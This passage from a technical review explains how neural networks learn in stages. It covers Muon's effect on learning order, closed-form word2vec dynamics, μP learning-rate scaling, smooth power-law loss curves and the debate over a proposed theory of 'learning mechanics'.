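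In Bartolomaeus and Rauhut's main experiments, the network had to recover a vector with three nonzero entries out of 100 from 20 measurements. The shift grew in proportion to the step size, both with full batches and with batches of five. The shift had almost no effect on the guarantee of sparsity compared with the scale of the starting weights. They also warn that the shift doesn't directly promote sparsity, since it puts the largest penalty on the entries that move most. Training converged even with steps larger than the theorem allows, so its condition on the step size is stricter than necessary.

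### Muon and the order of learning

Changing the optimiser can alter the learning order. Muon, introduced in 2024, has become a common alternative to Adam, and the developers of the language model DeepSeek-V4 used it. It takes the gradient of each weight matrix (with momentum), computes its singular value decomposition approximately, and sets all the nonzero singular values to 1, which is called orthogonalisation. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) analysed spectral gradient descent, a simplified version that orthogonalises exactly and omits momentum. They credit the result for linear networks to Vasudeva and colleagues.

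For a linear network with one hidden layer and aligned weights, the gradient of the first matrix has one singular value per mode, b(s − u). Gradient flow uses these values as speeds, so a strong mode grows faster. Orthogonalisation replaces each of them with 1 as long as the mode is incomplete. The two weights of every mode then follow

da/dt = 1,  db/dt = 1 until ab = s

From a start near zero, each mode's strength is the smaller of t² and s, and it is complete at t = √s. For the task with strengths 3 and 1:

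| Time t | Strong mode | Weak mode | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 4.06 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 1 | 0.28 |
| 1.73 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

(Time has a different meaning here from gradient flow, because the size of the gradient no longer affects the speed.)

The weak mode now finishes first. There is no plateau, since the update keeps its full size near the saddle at the origin, where the gradient is tiny. Partway through training, when gradient flow has learned only the strong mode, every entry of the end-to-end matrix is 1.5, so the network gives both examples the same output. Spectral gradient flow instead reaches the identity matrix at t = 1, so the network treats the two examples as unrelated.

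This removes most of the benefit of early stopping. In the earlier task with 100 noisy outputs and one true mode of strength 3, gradient flow reduced the squared distance from the true map from 9 to about 2.1 before fitting the noise modes increased it again. Spectral gradient flow learned the noise modes from the beginning, and the squared distance never fell below about 8.9.

With finite steps, a completed mode doesn't settle either, because any remaining error, however small, produces a full-size update. For s = 1 and η = 0.01, each step changes both weights by 0.01 and the mode's strength by about 0.02, so the strength keeps oscillating around its target. Dragutinović and colleagues saw such oscillations in simulations, and momentum did not remove them.

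They also extended the analysis to linear attention with separate key and query weights. Gradient flow learns the heads one at a time. If the heads start equally small, the waits are proportional to 1/λₖ², where λₖ is the variance along the kth input direction, so variances of 4, 2 and 1 give waits in the ratio 1 to 4 to 16. Spectral gradient flow learns all the heads together, and with long contexts it finishes learning them at times in the ratio 0.63 to 0.79 to 1 for the same variances. The proof assumes that the weights start aligned with the input directions. This assumption is stronger for spectral gradient flow than for gradient flow, because orthogonalised updates don't bring small random weights into alignment.

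### Tests of Muon

Dragutinović and colleagues then looked for tasks where learning everything at once does harm. In one experiment, they trained a convolutional network to classify handwritten digits, but added a bright pixel to every training image whose position indicated the correct digit. Networks trained with SGD relied on the digit's shape for much longer and still mostly followed it when it conflicted with the pixel, while networks trained with Muon ended up relying more on the pixel. When they made the pixel brighter, making it the stronger feature, the ranking reversed and Muon did better on images without the pixel. SGD's advantage therefore depends on whether the strong features are the ones that generalise.

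Another task had seven sources of input and seven types of output, connected through one shared linear layer. The network was trained on only 14 of the 49 possible pairings, although the same rule applied to all of them. With SGD it also solved the unseen pairings, and its shared layer had a rank of about four, as the rule required. With spectral gradient descent it learned only the pairings it was trained on, because orthogonalisation removes the speed advantage that shared weights have in the race between pathways described in the previous section.

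In their last test, a small transformer with two attention layers learned to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. When trained with SGD, it could also count in steps of −2 almost as well as in steps of 2, but not when trained with Muon. This is weaker evidence than the linear task, because SGD's advantage disappeared when the researchers used cross-entropy, added layer normalisation, or put ordinary hidden layers between the attention layers, all of which are standard in language models. It also disappeared when the heads had fewer dimensions.

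Adam also failed on the unseen step, as did AdamW, its variant with weight decay. Showing Muon the different steps in stages did not help. AdamW did better when the researchers switched on the network's weights one head at a time, imitating the order in which gradient descent would have used them. However, AdamW's success still varied greatly with the learning rate.

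## What the analyses say about large trained models

The exact solutions hold for networks far simpler than a language model, so experiments are needed to show whether they apply to large models. The most informative experiments compare a number calculated in advance with one measured during training on real data. Researchers have done this for word embeddings, image networks and learning rates, with mixed results. Most of the evidence from transformers is weaker because it shows only that their training resembles what the theory describes, and other mechanisms could explain the resemblance.

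### Word embeddings

Word2vec, an algorithm from 2013, represents each word by a vector called its embedding. Training increases the inner product of two words' embeddings if the words occur near each other in a text, and decreases it if the pair was drawn at random. Because the model depends on its trainable vectors only through their inner products, it is a linear network with one hidden layer. *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) solves a close approximation of word2vec's training.

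Let Pᵢⱼ be the frequency with which words i and j occur together, and PᵢPⱼ the frequency one would expect if words were independent. Karkada and colleagues replaced the word2vec loss with its fourth-order approximation for small embeddings, and weighted the word pairs so that frequent ones do not dominate. If the rows of W are the embeddings, training then fits WWᵀ to the matrix

Mᵢⱼ = 2(Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ)/(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

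Two words that occur together three times as often as chance would predict have an entry of 2(3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 1. The entry is 0 for words that co-occur exactly as often as chance and −2 for words that never do. From tiny random weights, each positive eigenvalue s of M is learned as a separate mode, with

du/dt = u(s − u)

This is the logistic equation of 2014 in a different unit of time.

Karkada and colleagues trained such models on 2 billion words of English Wikipedia, using the 10,000 most common words and embeddings with 200 dimensions. They describe the agreement between predicted and measured growth of the modes as excellent, even in its constant factors, although training used random batches, finite steps and fairly large starting weights. In word2vec itself the modes mix slightly during training. The finished embeddings also took a standard test of analogies, such as "man is to woman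 as king is to what?":

| Embeddings | Correct analogies |
|---|---|
| word2vec | 68.0% |
| Simplified model, after training | 65.1% |
| Strongest modes of M, without training | 66.3% |
| Strongest modes of the logarithm of Pᵢⱼ/PᵢPⱼ | 8.4% |
| The same, with negative entries set to zero | 50.6% |

The last two rows show why the choice of matrix matters. With unlimited dimensions, word2vec would fit the logarithm exactly. But the logarithm goes to minus infinity for words that never occur together, so a fit with only 200 dimensions uses most of its capacity on rare pairs. The entries of M, by contrast, stay between −2 and 2. Computing its modes takes about ten minutes on a consumer graphics card and replaces the training run.

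The three strongest modes correspond to biography, government and geography, all common topics on Wikipedia. More abstract concepts don't correspond to single modes. For example, the difference between "went" and "going" lies mostly along a handful of the strong modes. As training adds modes, the embeddings first capture more of what such word pairs have in common, and later mainly capture differences specific to each pair. The network therefore doesn't learn the concept at a single moment.

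This is the theory's best quantitative success on natural data, but the network was linear to begin with, and the result depends on how the word pairs are weighted. For most other weightings, nobody knows how to solve the equations. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) shows how much the weighting can matter. In its simplified model of next-word prediction, the modes appear one after another with squared error, but all at once with a suitably weighted squared error.

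### Image networks without labels

Self-supervised learning trains a network on images without labels. In a method called Barlow Twins, the network converts two random crops of the same image into two embeddings of d numbers each. The loss is lowest when the two embeddings match and their d components are uncorrelated. Simon, Knutins and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stepwise Nature of Self-Supervised Learning*, solved this for a single weight matrix W. Let Γ be the average correlation matrix between the two crops. The loss is then the squared distance between WΓWᵀ and the identity matrix. Along a direction in which Γ has the eigenvalue γ, the corresponding entry c of WΓWᵀ follows

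dc/dt = 8γc(1 − c)

A direction that starts at 0.000001 is half learned at t = 1.73 if γ = 1 and at t = 3.45 if γ = 0.5. The loss starts near d and falls by 1 as each direction is learned. The learning curves are S-shaped, even though the model has no hidden layer, because the loss contains W multiplied by itself.

| Network and data | Starting weights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One weight matrix, 500 images from CIFAR-10 | Tiny | Times and sizes of the steps match the formula |
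| ResNet-50, images from STL-10 | Small | Clear steps, but the predictions fit poorly |
| ResNet-50, images from STL-10 | Standard | Directions still grow in sequence, sometimes a few at a time |

Simon and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard deep convolutional network, with Barlow Twins and two similar methods, SimCLR and VICReg, and saw steps with all three. They did not immediately see steps with a fourth method, BYOL. To predict which directions a deep network learns, they replaced the correlations between raw images with the network's neural tangent kernel. The kernel from the start of training gave such poor predictions that they left the curves out of their plots. The kernel from the end of training captured a little over half of the space spanned by a 50-dimensional embedding. That is well above chance, but computing this kernel requires the trained network, so it can't be used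 to predict in advance what the network will learn.

The rank had to increase in these experiments, because the loss reaches its minimum only when all d dimensions are in use, but it did not have to increase in separate steps. The experiments therefore support the theory's account of how learning proceeds in these networks, but not of what they learn or when.

### Choosing learning rates for larger models

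Developers would like to find a good learning rate on a small model and use it on a large one. The wide linear network from the section on lazy learning, with m hidden units and an output factor α, shows when this works. After it has learned a target s, its kernel is

K = 2α√(m²α² + s²)

With a single output, the kernel is also the sharpness of the minimum, so the largest stable step is 2/K. For s = 10:

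| Hidden units m | Largest stable step, α = 1/√m | Largest stable step divided by m, α = 1/m |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

With α = 1/√m, networks become lazy as the width m grows, and the largest safe step size changes. They keep learning features if α = 1/m, and a step size proportional to m, such as 0.05m, is then equally safe at every width. This second scaling is the simplest case of the maximal update parameterisation, or μP, a set of rules for scaling starting weights and learning rates with width.

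Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization*, derived the same behaviour for deep linear networks with Gaussian starting weights, random training data and finite steps. Their equations track how strongly the signals in each layer correlate between steps, and account for limited width and data. In their simulations, the best learning rate rose with width under the lazy scaling and stayed nearly constant under μP. In residual networks, the best learning rate changed by several orders of magnitude with depth unless each layer's contribution was divided by the square root of the depth. The theoretical curves agreed with these simulations, but all the networks were linear and the data synthetic.

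The evidence from realistic models concerns μP itself. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) review experiments that trained transformers of different widths to predict Wikipedia text. Under the usual scaling, the best learning rate fell as the models became wider, but under μP it hardly changed. μP came from a separate analysis of infinitely wide networks in 2021, so the deep linear theory explains a rule that was already in use. Simon, Kunin and colleagues add that theory still does not fully explain why the rule works so well at practical widths. Developers can use such a rule to set the learning rate, but not to predict what the model will learn.

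### A conservation law that the optimiser breaks

Gradient flow also predicts that the average row of a language model's last layer, the readout matrix, stays exactly constant during training. The matrix has one row for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the model scores a token by the inner product of its row with the final hidden state h. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the gradients of all the rows add up to zero. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the first is correct, their rows' gradients are −0.5h, 0.3h and 0.2h. Simon, Kunin and colleagues list this symmetry among several that lead to conserved quantities. The rescaling symmetry similarly conserves a² − b² in the two-weight network.

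However, language models usually train with Adam, which rescales each weight's gradient separately, so the changes no longer cancel. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, studied the readout matrices of Pythia, a family of public language models with checkpoints saved throughout training. They had to subtract the average row from each checkpoint because that average grows. In this case, even an exact result about gradient flow explains little about the actual training run without a theory of the optimiser.

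### Resemblances in transformers

Three findings about transformers look like the staged learning of small networks. One is from *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength* (2024), in which Atanasov and colleagues saw staged loss curves in vision transformers when they made feature learning strong. Strong feature learning requires a small starting output, which tends to place a network near a saddle, and that alone can explain an initial plateau. The later drops are more interesting, but a drop in the total loss doesn't show whether the network has learned a mode, started using a new attention head or begun to recognise a difficult class. The stages also appeared in a setting chosen to bring them out, so they are not evidence that ordinary training has them.

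Boix-Adsera and colleagues, whose proof for diagonal weights appeared in an earlier section, also reported that in practical transformers, the rank of the difference between the current and starting weights gradually increases. The greedy low-rank account predicts this, but noise could contribute to the same pattern. The difference starts at zero, and random batches keep pushing the weights in new directions. The sum of ten random matrices of rank one almost always has rank ten, even though nothing has been learned. A stronger test would be to predict from the data which directions should appear, and in what order.

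Belrose and colleagues found in 2024 that language models match simple statistics of text before complex ones. This could be because the simple statistics correspond to strong modes, or because the models have not yet seen enough examples to estimate the complex ones. A vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10,000 word frequencies but 100 million word-pair frequencies. After reading a million words, a program that only counts would have good estimates of how often most common words occur, but no data on most pairs. Separating the two explanations would require training repeatedly on a fixed text, so that the number of examples stays the same while the weights change.

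Large models may also learn lazily during fine-tuning, the further training of a language model on a narrower task. Simon, Kunin and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning often changes the weights so little that the linear approximation nearly holds. If so, the neural tangent kernel describes fine-tuning better than it describes the original training.

### How staged learning can produce a smooth curve

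The loss of a large language model usually falls smoothly and follows a power law in the amount of training. This can be consistent with the plateaus and sudden drops that the theory predicts, because many S-shaped curves with different timing can add up to a smooth one.

Suppose that mode k has strength 1/k and starts at a thousandth of that strength. According to the 2014 formula with τ = 1, it is half learned at t = 3.45k, and the fraction still missing at time t is 999/(999 + e^(2t/k)). The loss is half the sum of the squared missing strengths. Since the fraction depends only on t/k, we can replace the sum over k by an integral over x = t/k:

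loss ≈ (1/2t) ∫ [999/(999 + e^(2x))]² dx ≈ 1.48/t

with x running from zero to infinity. The table compares this approximation with the full sum.

| Time t | Modes at least half learned | Loss | 1.48/t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.81 | 1.48 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.148 | 0.148 |
| 100 | 28 | 0.0148 | 0.0148 |
| 1,000 | 289 | 0.00148 | 0.00148 |

Once the network has learned the first few modes, the total loss follows a power law almost exactly, although each mode still stays near zero for a while and then rises. At t = 100, modes 22 to 42 are all between 10 and 90 per cent complete, so no single rise stands out. With only three modes, of strengths 1, 0.1 and 0.01, the same formula gives separate drops in the loss near t = 3.5, 35 and 345.

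A network that doesn't learn in stages can produce the same power law. In a single weight matrix, for example, the error along each input direction decays exponentially from the start. If the input variance and the squared target weight along direction k are both 1/k, the loss starts at 0.82, as in the staged example, and approaches 0.25/t. A smooth loss curve therefore doesn't show whether a network learned in stages. Telling the two networks apart requires measuring the modes separately, as Karkada and colleagues did, or at least splitting the loss by type of example.

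### Deriving scaling laws

Scaling laws describe how the loss of a model falls as its size, its training data and the computation spent on it increase. Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Frontiers*, derive all three laws from one picture of learning. They assume that a task consists of independent patterns whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, so that the k-th most common pattern has a frequency proportional to k^(−α), with α above 1. They also assume that a model learns frequent patterns before rare ones. At any point there is then a rank k* that separates learned from unlearned patterns, and the part of the loss that training can still remove is proportional to the total frequency of the unlearned ones:

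loss ∝ k*^(−(α−1))

Zou and colleagues assume that k* is proportional to N^γ for a model with N parameters, where γ is at most 1. A pattern of frequency p is missing from a data set of D examples with probability (1 − p)^D, which is close to 1 if p is far below 1/D. The frontier therefore lies where k^(−α) is about 1/D, so k* is proportional to D^(1/α). With α = 1.5 and γ = 1, the loss falls as N^(−1/2) and D^(−1/3), so reducing it to a tenth takes 100 times as many parameters or 1,000 times as much data, provided that nothing else limits the loss.

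For computation, they analyse gradient descent and assume that the gradients of different patterns are almost perpendicular. Each pattern then trains almost independently of the others, as the modes do when the starting weights are aligned. They treat the scarcest of the three resources as determining the loss. They say this reconciles two well-known results on how best to use a fixed amount of computation, one from 2020 that favoured larger models and one from 2022 that favoured more data.

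The derivation is simple and general, but it assumes what an analysis of training would have to prove. Real patterns often depend on one another. For example, a model can hardly learn to use legal terms correctly before it has learned any grammar. Gradient descent also doesn't always learn frequent patterns first, because how fast it learns a mode also depends on how much that mode affects the output. Any data exponent between 0 and 1 corresponds to some value of α (an exponent of 0.1, for example, gives α = 1.11), so a good fit tests the derivation only if someone measures α separately. Simon, Kunin and colleagues conclude that no existing theory can reliably predict the exponents of realistic models in advance.

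### What the theory takes as given

In a linear network, the modes can be computed from the data with a standard matrix decomposition. For a deep nonlinear network trained on natural images or text, nobody knows which matrix to decompose, or whether any single matrix would be enough. Simon, Kunin and colleagues list a theory of natural data and a precise definition of a feature among the field's open problems.

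The theory also does not predict when a large model will acquire a given capability, and even measuring that moment is difficult. He et al. gave an early checkpoint of Pythia-1B the words "The keys to the cabinet", and the model gave "is" a higher probability than "are" as the next word. When they combined the same hidden state with the readout matrix from the end of training, "are" became more probable than "is". The hidden state already contained the relevant information, but the checkpoint's own readout matrix did not yet turn it into the correct prediction. As in the two-weight network, the output is a product of two factors that both change during training, so its growth alone does not show which factor developed late.

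He et al. found that the readout, the model's last layer, reorganises between 0.4 and 1.1 per cent of the way through Pythia's training. They then trained 31-million-parameter models that differed only in the readout's learning rate, which they set to a quarter of the standard value, the standard value or four times it. A higher rate closed the gap between what the hidden states contained and what the outputs showed sooner, with little effect on the final loss. They trained each model only once, but they varied the suspected cause directly. The step at which a model appears to learn something may therefore depend partly on the readout's learning rate.

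A large model's goals and behaviour are even harder to explain with these analyses. The equations describe how training reduces a given loss. A model's behaviour on inputs unlike its training data depends on which of many possible solutions it has found. For linear networks, results on implicit bias sometimes identify that solution exactly. No comparable result exists for a language model that goes through pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, each with its own loss. Simon, Kunin and colleagues list as an open question whether solvable models could ever be useful for reinforcement learning.

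### The dispute over a "learning mechanics"

Simon, Kunin and colleagues nevertheless argue that a scientific theory of deep learning is emerging, and they propose to call it learning mechanics. They are optimistic mainly because researchers know the architecture, data, loss and update rule exactly, and can record every weight at every step. The result is hard to understand because it is complex, but physicists have often dealt with complex systems by predicting averages instead of the motion of each particle. As evidence, they point to solvable models such as deep linear networks, simplifications in very wide networks, and regularities such as scaling laws and the edge of stability. They also cite the success of μP and the similarity of the representations that different large models learn.

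Some researchers think a theory of training could help with AI safety. Governments can hardly regulate a technology that nobody can describe clearly, and a theory could identify the quantities that matter. It could also support mechanistic interpretability, which tries to find the algorithms inside trained networks. Researchers in that field often assume that concepts correspond to directions in a network's activity, that only a few are active at a time, and that each has an identifiable location. A theory of training could show when these assumptions hold. The word-embedding result does this on a small scale by deriving such directions from the statistics of the text. The neural tangent kernel is already used for data attribution, which traces a model's output back to the training examples that influenced it.

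Critics accept that some theory of this kind may exist but doubt that it will be broad or useful. They think it has so far mainly explained facts that experiments had already established. They grant that μP is an exception, but point out that researchers can also find such rules by experiment or with a very simple model. They also report that engineers who train language models have found little use for the academic theory. Finally, they object to its scope, because learning mechanics does not try to identify the algorithm that a particular network has learned and so could not be used to audit that network.

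The calculation of stable step sizes above bears on both sides of the argument about μP. As the critics say, it takes a few lines and needs none of the heavier mathematics in the literature. But it uses a simple model, a linear network under gradient flow, and the value of such models is in dispute.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues anticipate several of these objections. They answer the charge that decades of work have produced no theory by arguing that theorists have only recently had so much to measure in large models, and that other sciences also took decades to mature. They do not expect to explain a whole language model soon, but argue that partial theories of learning rates, optimisers and data attribution are useful in the meantime. They also address the suggestion that AI systems will work out the theory before people do, replying that progress is more likely to come from people working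 with AI, and that human oversight of AI is safer if people understand the theory themselves.

Another disagreement is about where to look for an explanation. Some theorists admire the mathematics of training but take its failure to explain frontier models as a sign that the answer lies in the structure of the data. They argue that a model can generalise only if its training data and its new task have something in common, and that nobody can yet describe this common structure precisely. Sceptics reply that generalisation depends just as much on the learner, since a rock learns nothing from any data set. Nor is the need to consider the data a new discovery, since experiments in 2016 had shown that networks can fit random labels. The sceptics also see no reason to expect a theory of data to be more useful in practice. They think a better example for research is the small, mathematically simple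 studies of how networks store more concepts than they have units, which led to sparse autoencoders, an interpretability tool that at least one leading AI company uses. Simon, Kunin and colleagues hold that the field needs theories of both data and training.

The two sides would also judge success differently. Simon, Kunin and colleagues want accurate predictions from first principles. Their goals include far less trial and error in choosing training settings, tools for designing data sets and a firm basis for safety work. They expect their ten open problems, including predicting scaling exponents in advance, to be solved within about a decade. Much of their approach rests on the belief that finite networks approximate infinite ones, and they say that a general benefit of finite size that could not be obtained in any other way would count against that belief. New insights of clear practical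 value for large models would persuade the critics. The word-embedding solution already meets the first standard, while μP is the only strong candidate so far for the second. The two sides are closer on behaviour. Simon, Kunin and colleagues compare their theory, learning mechanics, to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals to psychology. They place learning mechanics farthest from the study of capabilities, personality and goals.
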